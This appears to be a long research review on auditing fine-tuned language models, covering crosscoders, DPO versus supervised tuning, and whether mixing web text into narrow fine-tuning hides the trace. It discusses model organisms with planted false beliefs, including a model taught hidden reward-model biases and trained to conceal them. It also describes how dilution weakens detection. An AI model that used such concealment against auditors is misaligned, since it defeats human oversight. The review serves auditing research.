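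The last two rows, by comparison, start from models that could already chat or reason. The crosscoder for the medical model was given 39 million tokens of medical text, but the BatchTopK version had no entry that belonged to the tuned model alone, and only 13 entries passed the looser count. This fits the common finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do. Turning a base model into an assistant seems to add more that is new, or at least more that the crosscoder can separate.

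BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors entries that both models use. An entry that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model counts as 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over an entry that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the strongest entries separately for each model. This produced more chat-only entries but also more decoupled ones, and they kept the original version.

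### Do the chat-specific entries affect behaviour?

An entry may belong to the chat model and still have no influence on what it writes. To test for influence, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into chat activations by adding a chosen set of entries S:

h(S) = h + Σ fⱼ d′ⱼ, summed over the entries in S

They fed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They tested this on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies.

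The gap between the base and chat models was more than three times as large over the first nine scored tokens as over whole replies, so the models differ most in how they begin an answer. Using everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the models closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over whole replies. The two versions performed almost identically here.

Ranking entries by the length measure, Δ, identified the useful ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ and split them into an upper and a lower half. The upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, entries with higher Δ did no better than those with lower Δ, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 entries by Latent Scaling instead brought them almost level with BatchTopK,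 so the L1 dictionary did contain useful entries among the false ones.

Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour depends on template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. About 40% of the chat-only entries are active mainly on these tokens. When the researchers used the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, this worked as well as adding the upper half of the entries, or slightly better. Connor Kissane and colleagues had earlier trained a crosscoder without Gemma's chat template, and it contained only 265 chat-only entries. The missing template tokens may be one reason, though its dictionary was also less than a quarter of the size.

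Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what chat tuning does.

### Concepts found in the chat model

Minder and colleagues interpreted the BatchTopK entries for Gemma 2 2B by looking at the texts that activated them, guessing the concept, and writing new prompts to test the guess. Some of their examples, and one about the Eiffel Tower from Dumas and colleagues, show how specific the entries can be. The numbers in brackets are activation strengths, which can be compared only within a row.

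| Concept | Active on | Weak or inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| False information from the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
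| Requests for a summary | An instruction to summarise a passage (100.6) | An instruction to critique the same passage (16.7) |

Other entries respond to jokes, requests to rewrite text, questions that omit necessary information, and the answer length the user wants. One is active almost entirely on template tokens, after the model has refused a request.

Steering supports these interpretations. The researchers asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" while adding the direction for harmful instructions, and it replied that it could not provide instructions because the process required safety precautions. When they added the direction for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned against reducing people to stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed making cheese.

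These concepts describe situations in a conversation rather than topics. A reader could reasonably infer from the list that the chat data contained refusals, corrections and summarising tasks, so the list would be a readable trace of a kind. The researchers did not check such inferences against Gemma's actual training data, so it is unclear how much of that data an auditor could reconstruct.

The entries also don't show that chat tuning created the concepts. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot tell a new concept from an existing one that has become active in new contexts. For some of the 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the directions were nearly the same in both models, but the two entries were almost never active on the same text. The base model may already have had these concepts and used them in other contexts.

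Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma base model one after another with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. But when asked who had trained them, the early hybrids named ChatGPT and OpenAI, and the right answer, Gemma and Google, appeared only after layers 20 to 25 of 26. They suggest that the chat layers represent the fact that the model is a chatbot, and the base layers then identify it as the best-known chatbot in the pre-training data.

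### Learning a dictionary of differences

Dumas and colleagues also questioned whether crosscoders are the best tool. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences between Gemma's chat and base models, so none of its capacity went to concepts the two models share. In the same kind of causal test, its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, against about 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 entries still closed 82%, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

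Like ADL, this method starts from h′ − h, but it learns from the differences on individual tokens of chat and web text, while ADL averages them over the openings of web pages. Most of what makes the chat model behave differently is thus present in the activation differences at that layer. So if the average doesn't reveal chat tuning, the cause can be the averaging or the choice of text.

The bias towards shared concepts also hampers crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, counters this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards accurate prediction of the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for entries that are not shared, and only these may contribute to that prediction. Part of its training text consists of replies that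 one model or the other wrote to general prompts, which brings out differences in behaviour without requiring the fine-tuning data. In each of ten narrow model organisms, the method found an entry that controlled the trained behaviour, whereas ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in at most five. Adding the cake direction to the original model made it endorse the 450°F oven, a claim it otherwise rejected. When the method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no entry stood out, so it does not always find a difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* does not test the method on base and chat models, where the changes are more varied, and its success with narrow tuning may not carry over to them.

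### What ADL's null result rules out

ADL found no clear trace of chat tuning in the two Llama pairs it examined, both of which also appear in the crosscoder experiments. The BatchTopK crosscoder assigned 97 entries to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 17 to that of Llama 3.2 1B. Only 13 of the 97 and two of the 17 were clearly false. These results show a difference above baseline, which is enough to rule out the idea that chat tuning leaves no signal. They don't show how readable the difference is, because the detailed work on what the entries mean was on Gemma.

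The null result is evidence only against a constant shift that is present even at the start of an unrelated web page and that decodes into the vocabulary of the chat data or pushes answers towards it. Chat tuning may still leave a constant shift without such content. For example, Minder and colleagues noticed that activations in Gemma 2 2B are generally larger in the chat model than in the base model, which is only a difference in size.

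ADL may miss the rest partly because web pages do not contain the template tokens, where much of the chat model's distinctive processing happens. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models trained on bad medical advice and on the word-guessing game also learned from conversations, and ADL could still detect their topics on web text. Ordinary chat data is broader than theirs, so it has no single subject that would affect the model's processing of all text. Running ADL on text in chat format would help to separate the two explanations. If the template matters most, ADL should detect more in a broad chat model on that text than on web text.

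If ADL finds nothing, it is less likely that a model's training ended with a large set of documents on one subject, although ADL also misses some narrow tuning, as the biased medical models of Wang and colleagues show. An auditor can infer very little from a blank result about whether chat tuning taught the model to flatter its users. That habit would appear when someone asks for an opinion, and the first five tokens of a web page, which ADL examines, rarely contain such a request.

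## Preference fine-tuning compared with supervised chat tuning

Most chat models have had preference tuning as well as supervised tuning, so an activation difference between the base and chat versions reflects both. A habit such as flattery could come from either kind of tuning.

### What each method trains a model to do

Supervised tuning minimises

loss = −log π(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the response in the training data, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that response. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1, so training pushes the model to imitate everything about the response, including its subject and phrasing.

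In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and something else scores them. Training then minimises −A(x, y) log π(y | x), where the advantage A is positive for responses that scored better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt and negative for those that scored worse. This makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, works from fixed pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

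loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The function σ maps their difference, multiplied by β, to a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, the preferred response becomes twice as likely, and the rejected one becomes half as likely. The ratio between them has grown fourfold, so σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

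The constant β controls how far the model may move. With β at 0.1, the same loss would require the ratio to grow about a millionfold. The frozen copy also has a purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, and the best model under that penalty has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, DPO solves this equation for the reward and substitutes the result into a model of human preferences, which builds the penalty into the loss.

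The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore make the preferred response less likely, provided the rejected one falls further (*Stable Preference Optimization*, 2025). *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case with three possible answers. A model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0, and a third answer 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. Supervised tuning on the preferred answer would keep raising its probability until it reached 1.

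### Why the model may change less

One reason is the form of the DPO loss gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the weights. *P²-DPO* (2026) shows that, for a single pair, this gradient is proportional to the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one, so whatever the two have in common tends to cancel. If both answers are about cakes, making baking words more likely raises the probability of both and does little to reduce the loss. The factor that scales each step also shrinks as the gap widens, from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 in the example above.

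The other reason applies when the model learns from its own responses. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can eliminate the wrong one and keep the correct ones in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised tuning on a dataset that always uses the rarer correct answer pushes that answer's probability from 0.1 towards 1. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the proportional solution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any fully correct solution.

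The researchers tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with maths, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had changed the model's output probabilities much less. On the science questions, they also tested whether this was because the model trained on its own text or because it learned from bad examples. Reinforcement learning without bad examples still stayed close to the original model, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses fixed pairs, behaved like supervised tuning. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the use of bad examples. DPO also normally uses fixed pairs, so it may stay close to the original model only when those pairs resemble what the model would write.

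### Toxicity in GPT-2 and larger models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a model's internals before and after DPO in an early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT2-medium to avoid toxic language, using pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations, and a steered version of it generated the toxic ones. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

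DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Lee and colleagues had found neurons that, when active, add a vector to the residual stream that promotes insults and swear words, and DPO left those vectors intact. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons activate less strongly. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458.

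Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. In GPT-2 and three newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, they copied the toxic neurons' activations from the DPO-tuned version into the original. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, about half of which moved towards toxicity. Copying the activations of just the neurons that moved away from toxicity reduced it more than DPO had in two models, and nearly as much in the other two.

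Neither experiment included a supervised model for comparison. The experiments show that DPO can alter behaviour through small, widespread changes, but supervised tuning might do the same. GPT-2 also had little to learn from preferred text that it had written itself.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after each stage of training. It groups DPO with reinforcement learning. The DPO stage of Tulu 3, an openly documented family of chat models, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Across all the preference and reinforcement learning stages examined, 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% in supervised stages.

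Much of that contrast depends on numerical precision. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but rounding hides about 99% of the resulting updates. Small steps can still add up over many rounds. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged.

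A more careful count still finds a difference in the stored weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues had used with one suited to bfloat16. Their list includes models that others had trained from the same base:

| Base model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised, maths and code | 0.6% |
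| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 68.3% |

The models in each pair share a starting point but differ in their training examples, learning rate and amount of training. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so developers usually use lower ones than in supervised tuning, and this alone would leave more weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues think the lower learning rate is not the full explanation, because the changes also fall in consistent places.

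Two further results from Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the data matters more than the algorithm. Supervised tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. These results come from different models, but Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that supervised tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning did. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left almost the same share of weights unchanged with a penalty for drifting (69.8%) as without one (68.8%), although Lee and colleagues had guessed that the penalty kept the changes small.

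The locations of the changed weights are a poor guide to the training data. Five models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and were trained on different data with different algorithms, yet their sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the original model largely determines where reinforcement learning makes visible changes.

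### One direction or many

Small changes to many weights could still push activations in a single direction. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that this is nearly all DPO does. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets, then measured how its last-layer activations differed from the original model's on each of a set of new prompts. Most of these differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average, and the second strongest direction was less than a tenth as strong as the first. Subtracting the average difference from the tuned model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour.

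Their mathematical argument is narrower than their conclusion. The model computes the logit of a token as the dot product of the last activation h with a vector e for that token. For two possible next tokens after the same text, this gives

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

so the quickest way to favour the preferred token is to move h along e⁺ − e⁻. But this direction is different for every pair of tokens, and whole responses soon diverge, after which the two tokens no longer follow the same text. *MetaSteer* (2026), which builds on the argument, restricts the identity to a single next-token comparison and describes the constant shift as a local approximation. The measurements are therefore the better evidence for a shared direction, though without a supervised model they can't show that it is peculiar to DPO. They also don't justify the paper's larger claim that DPO changes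 how a model behaves and not what it believes.

Other results suggest that one direction isn't enough to represent varied preferences. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), adding a fixed vector to Gemma-2-2B-it lowered the loss on a broad preference dataset from 6.99 to 5.39, but could not capture preferences that depend on context. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from Tulu 3's DPO stage spanned 99.8% of the possible dimensions. That finding is compatible with a dominant direction in the activations, because a complicated change in weights can have a simple effect on a particular set of prompts.

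*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also reports that preference tuning works through a few directions, concentrated in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. But the experiment compares the base model with the Instruct version, which the paper describes as the product of supervised tuning. The experiment used preference pairs to test the models, so its result concerns chat tuning as a whole rather than preference tuning alone.

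### Checkpoints from successive stages

Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. The OLMo 2 models went through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to recover facts the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed to remember from its prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations in story writing.

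| Model and measurement | Supervised stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy | Rose from 0.787 to 0.953 | Little change |
| OLMo 2 7B, failures to recall, out of 400 | Fell from 194 to 58 | Fell from 58 to 49 |
| OLMo 2 7B, range of continuations | Fell by 42.3% | Fell by 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B, range of continuations | Fell by 14.9% | Fell by 25.6% |

The supervised stage had the larger effect on every measure in the 7B model, but DPO narrowed the 13B model's stories more. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found that steering OLMo 2 32B along a direction associated with good or bad internal states influenced the model's choices, and that this influence grew markedly, mainly during DPO. However, the direction came from the final model, so it may have been less suitable for the earlier checkpoints.

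Reinforcement learning can also affect a model's representations differently from DPO. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that, in a Tulu 3.1 model, the final reinforcement learning stage steadily reduced the number of dimensions that the representations effectively use, in sharp contrast to the supervised and DPO stages.

Such comparisons follow one model through successive training stages, but the data, the algorithm and the amount of training all change at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.2 million supervised examples but only 260,000 preference pairs for the Instruct version of the newer OLMo 3 7B. DPO also starts from a model that can already chat, so a small effect from DPO may only mean that the model had little left to learn.

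OLMo 3 includes models that avoid the last problem because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 in one of these models over 2,400 steps of training on code, while the accuracy of a retrained probe showed no clear trend. The model apparently became worse at using information that its activations still contained. There is no supervised model trained on the same code problems for comparison.

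Shenfeld and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these studies. They held the starting model and prompts fixed and compared many training runs at equal accuracy, though not at equal amounts of training. A program could check the answers to their tasks, so the result may not carry over to human preferences about tone or helpfulness.

### Whether the preference data is readable

These measurements don't show what an auditor could infer about the preference data. The size of a change doesn't determine how easily it can be read. For example, Minder and colleagues could still identify the topic of narrow fine-tuning after adding the whole change from base to chat model on top of it.

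Crosscoders can compare the concepts in a base model with those in its tuned version. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its supervised version, and another on the base model and its reinforcement learning version. In both, most entries had directions of similar length in the two models, but the patterns among the few entries specific to one model differed strikingly between the two crosscoders. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared DPO with two related methods and found that all three kept most of the base model's concepts. But DPO moved information about which response is better into directions perpendicular to the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only adds a constant shift. Neither paper identifies the training data from the entries.

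Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by training versions of their biased medical models with supervised tuning and with DPO. ADL found almost nothing in any version trained only on the medical data, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether DPO hides a topic better. It also covers only narrow tuning. None of the stage-by-stage studies applied ADL to a general chat model from just before and just after preference tuning, a test that would show whether that stage alone leaves a readable trace.

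The overfitting account holds that a constant push appears because it helps with every training example. If so, such a test should reveal little about the topics of the preference data, since the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt share a topic. It might reveal how they differ, such as in politeness or length. The shift in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 fits this, because it led away from toxicity and their training pairs differed mainly in toxicity. But Lee and colleagues knew what to look for. The vector that Raina and colleagues found could be decoded in the same way as ADL's to see whether someone without that knowledge would recognise it.

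## Web text mixed into narrow fine-tuning data

If the overfitting account is right, mixing unrelated text into the narrow documents should weaken the trace, because training on that text penalises a constant push towards the documents' topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this prediction by mixing in ordinary web pages. The result is also relevant to models other than model organisms, because developers sometimes add general text to specialised training data so that a model keeps its older skills.

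### Diluting the false facts

The researchers kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 pages from C4, a public corpus of web text. They trained three small chat models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma3 1B) on topics that included the cake tips, the Kansas vote and a false account of how a drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval. They applied ADL to each model as before.

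| Narrow to web documents | Web share of the mixture | Result with ADL |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0% | Clear trace in all three models |
| 1:0.1 | 9% | Marked drop, with Llama already at baseline |
| 1:1 | 50% | No agent averaged above grade 2 |
| 1:2 | 67% | Steering close to baseline in all three, some relevant tokens left in Qwen |

Adding just 4,000 web pages reduced the trace in Llama 3.2 1B to baseline. In the other two models, the trace faded more steadily as the share of web text grew, and the relevant tokens never disappeared completely in Qwen3 1.7B. When web text and narrow fine-tuning data were mixed in equal parts, the agents on average identified at most the rough topic.

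The steering results measure how closely a steered answer resembles the tuning data, which became more varied as web pages were added. Some of the fall in similarity may therefore come from the change in the tuning data rather than from weaker steering. Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones is more reliable, and by that measure steering had almost stopped working at a 1:2 ratio.

The drop at 1:0.1 is larger than a simple version of the overfitting account would predict. Suppose a constant push of strength s changes the loss on a cake document by −s + s²/2, which is lowest at s = 1. On a web page, which the original model already predicts well, suppose the push only does harm and adds s²/2. With r web pages for every cake document, the total is

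−s + (1 + r) s²/2

which is lowest at s = 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.1 the best push is still 0.91, and at r = 2 it is 0.33. A model that had to apply the same push everywhere should thus have lost only about a tenth of it at the first step.

The drop may be larger because a few thousand web pages taught the models to lean towards baking only in documents that look like the synthetic ones. ADL is applied to the openings of web pages, where such a model would show little of this push towards baking. A modest weakening of the push might also be enough to remove baking words from a list of 20 tokens. Applying ADL to the mixed models on baking text as well as web text would help to separate these explanations.

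Minder and colleagues also repeated their causal test on the 1:2 models. The replacement along the average difference harmed predictions on the false-fact documents about half as much as it had in the undiluted models. The mixed models had trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the original, which should have made the replacement more harmful. So the average difference helped less with the false-fact documents than before, but it still helped. On web text, the replacement now made predictions slightly worse. The researchers' explanation is that the average difference had come to reflect the web pages too.

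### What the models still learned

Fine-tuning leaves a weaker signal in a model that has learned less from it, so the researchers also measured how strongly each model favored the false facts. Their score averages three tests. In the first, the model chooses between a true and a false answer. In the second, it answers an open question, and a language model judges whether the answer supports the true or the false version. In the third, it reads a true and a false account of the world and reasons about which is more likely.

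The score fell as web text was added, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Llama's trace also faded the most, but its result is less impressive because it had absorbed the facts least well. The score fell considerably less in Qwen and Gemma, so they give better evidence that a model can keep a false belief while its trace fades.

Other experiments suggest that added web text need not interfere much with learning. In an early test, *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then checked whether the models could act as those chatbots without seeing the descriptions again. To make the fine-tuning data more like pre-training data, they mixed in OpenWebText, an open corpus of web pages. Accuracy fell slightly when web text made up 35% of the data, and the total drop was still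 modest at 80%, or four parts web text to one part descriptions. That is twice as much web text per part of descriptions as in the 1:2 models. However, each chatbot had 300 paraphrased descriptions, and without paraphrases the models failed at the task altogether.

Mixing web text into fine-tuning data can even improve a model's performance on the target domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on C4 and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They mixed fresh C4 text into the fine-tuning data, which they call replay, and shortened pre-training to keep the total number of steps the same. In all three domains, some amount of replay gave a lower loss on new text from the target domain than no replay. In the best case, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times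 as much target data to do as well.

Kotha and Liang found a similar benefit in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained it on 200 million tokens of Basque, mixing in general pre-training text, known as replay, raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. Replay helped most when the target material was rare in pre-training. They suggest that it reduces a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning and overfitting to a small sample.

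These results are hard to compare directly with the loss of false facts in Llama 3.2 1B. Predicting more text about a subject is a different task from stating something false about it, and real recipes on the web may weaken a belief in 450°F ovens. Kotha and Liang also searched for the amount of replay that worked best, while the dilution experiment kept adding web text to see how the trace changed. Still, a developer may have good reasons, unrelated to concealment, to mix in web text, and an auditor should expect to encounter models trained this way.

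### Other ways to weaken the trace

The researchers' other attempts to weaken the trace were less promising. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace but also weakened the false beliefs. Concept ablation, which removes the difference directions during training, had only a modest effect. Mixing in web text changes the incentive to learn a constant push towards the topic, whereas ablation leaves it in place because such a push still helps with every document.

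Another test used models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The researchers mixed this advice with unrelated conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, instead of with web pages. The trace weakened but did not disappear, and an agent with ADL still scored higher than one that had only 50 questions. The trace may have persisted partly because training on the added conversations penalises an unwanted push in chats, whereas ADL measures it on web pages.

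The harmful behaviour also persisted. The share of coherent answers that a grader rated as badly misaligned depended much more on the topic than on the mixing. It was highest for the financial models and lowest for the medical ones, and adding conversations lowered it only slightly for some topics. The added data thus weakened the trace more than it corrected the behaviour. Minder and colleagues recommend that anyone building a model organism mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour, though they can't be sure that this removes every artificial clue.

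### Counting tokens instead of averaging activations

All of these results depend on ADL, so a weaker trace might only mean that ADL has become a poor way to find it. Kocher and colleagues examined the same kind of diluted models with Diff Mining, which compares logits. For a text x and a possible next token v, the logit difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ′ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x)

where ℓ is the original model's logit and ℓ′ the fine-tuned model's. Their recommended settings take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web samples, which gives 30,000 contexts. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it makes the list of the K largest differences, with K usually 100:

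s(v) = number of contexts x in which Δᵥ(x) is among the K largest

An invented case shows how this differs from taking an average. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, K is 1, and a model trained on cake documents reads the openings of four web pages:

| Logit difference on | "cake" | "goal" | "tax" | Token listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A football report | 0.6 | 4.0 | −0.2 | "goal" |
| A tax guide | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | "cake" |
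| A thread about a leaking tap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | "cake" |
| Shipping terms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | "cake" |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | |
| **Count** | 3 | 1 | 0 | |

"Goal" ranks first by average because of one large change in the football report, but "cake" ranks first by count because each page can add only one point to a token's score.

The signal can also come from tokens that the model would almost never write. In the thread about the tap, suppose the original logits for the three tokens are −6.0, −1.0 and 2.0, and the tuned ones are −5.6, −0.9 and 2.2. The probability of "cake" rises only from about 0.03% to 0.04%. Someone reading the model's answers would not notice, but "cake" still has the largest logit difference of the three. Such unlikely tokens make up the tail of the distribution, which contains nearly the whole vocabulary at any given moment.

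Kocher and colleagues report that in a Qwen3 1.7B cake model, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, a rise of that size would increase a token's probability from one in a million to about 19 in a million. The logit for "Applied", which has less to do with baking, rose in about two thirds of contexts, by an average of 0.67.

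ADL, by contrast, averages first, so a topic appears in a short list only if it is among the strongest parts of the average. Web text in the training data causes other changes, which can displace the topic from that list. Counting keeps the contexts separate until the end, so weak evidence from many contexts can add up.

This also explains why a token can be found without rising in every context. In the results for narrow models, many of the top tokens appear on only 10% to 20% of the lists. That is still far above chance, since each list has 100 places and a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear on 0.1% of them. A median would miss a token that rises strongly in a tenth of contexts and barely changes in the rest, and an average would shrink its rise tenfold.

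Kocher and colleagues tried ranking tokens by the mean or median logit difference and report noisy or null results. They don't give figures, and the finding is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier result that average differences at the last layer were very readable in undiluted models. Their tests of K fit the explanation better. On a cake model trained with one web page for every two narrow documents, very short lists worked worse, while lists of 100 or more tokens worked well. The relevant words apparently often ranked some way below the tokens with the largest changes.

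The method can use log probabilities instead of logits. The two differ by the same amount for every token in a given context, so they produce the same lists. But a company that sells access to a model may reveal only the five or so most likely tokens, which cuts off the tail.

### The same dilution series read from logits

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL in every mixture, from no web text to 1:2. An agent given Diff Mining's tokens also earned higher grades throughout the range, including in mixtures where ADL had largely stopped helping.

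The comparison covers only one topic, cakes, and one model, Qwen3 1.7B, in which ADL never lost the relevant tokens completely. Llama 3.2 1B, where ADL's signal fell to baseline at 1:0.1, would have been a harder test. Kocher and colleagues also compared their method only with the version of ADL that uses the Logit Lens, which generally gives weaker results than Patchscope, so their lead over ADL with all its readouts might be smaller. Because their method reads the model's output while ADL reads the middle of the model, some of the advantage may come from the choice of layer rather than from counting.

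The researchers also tried the method on models trained on less uniform data than a set of cake documents, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words indicate a style of reasoning rather than a subject, so broad training can leave a readable trace when the samples share a style of writing.

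### An auditing test with 52 hidden biases

A more demanding case was an open copy of the model from the auditing contest with 52 hidden biases, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Its developers had taught it false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained it to conceal them. Here the signal was divided among dozens of subjects instead of being diluted with web text. A single pass over web pages produced tokens related to about a third of the biases, and other texts brought out more:

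| Probe text | Token | Share of lists | What reward models supposedly prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Code in the Kotlin language without nullable types |
| Web pages | "chocolate" | 12.5% | Recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| Web pages | "atomic" | 11.5% | Chemical elements followed by their atomic numbers |
| Web pages | "decimal" | 10.8% | Numbers with a decimal place, such as "15.0 push-ups" |
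| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
| School mathematics problems | "odds" | 14.5% | Probabilities written as odds |

The most frequent token on web pages was "AI", which appeared on about 60% of the lists and fits the theme that all the biases share. These lists give useful leads to an auditor who doesn't know where to start with a large model.

This result still falls well short of finding a third of the biases, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test the model on Kotlin code, but would have to discover the dislike of nullable types by experiment. Some of the matches, such as "math", "population" and "Tech", are so general that they would hardly narrow the search. Digits and common words such as "for" and "in" also rank among the top 52 tokens.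 The researchers did not run their agent on this model, so it is unclear how many biases someone could have worked out from the tokens alone.

### Whether web text removes the trace or hides it

Web text did not erase what the models had learned, since Qwen and Gemma still held most of their false beliefs when asked. But signs of those beliefs could disappear on unrelated text, where an auditor without a topic in mind has to look. They remained in the Qwen cake model, where Diff Mining could still detect the topic at 1:2, so the web text had partly hidden it from ADL.

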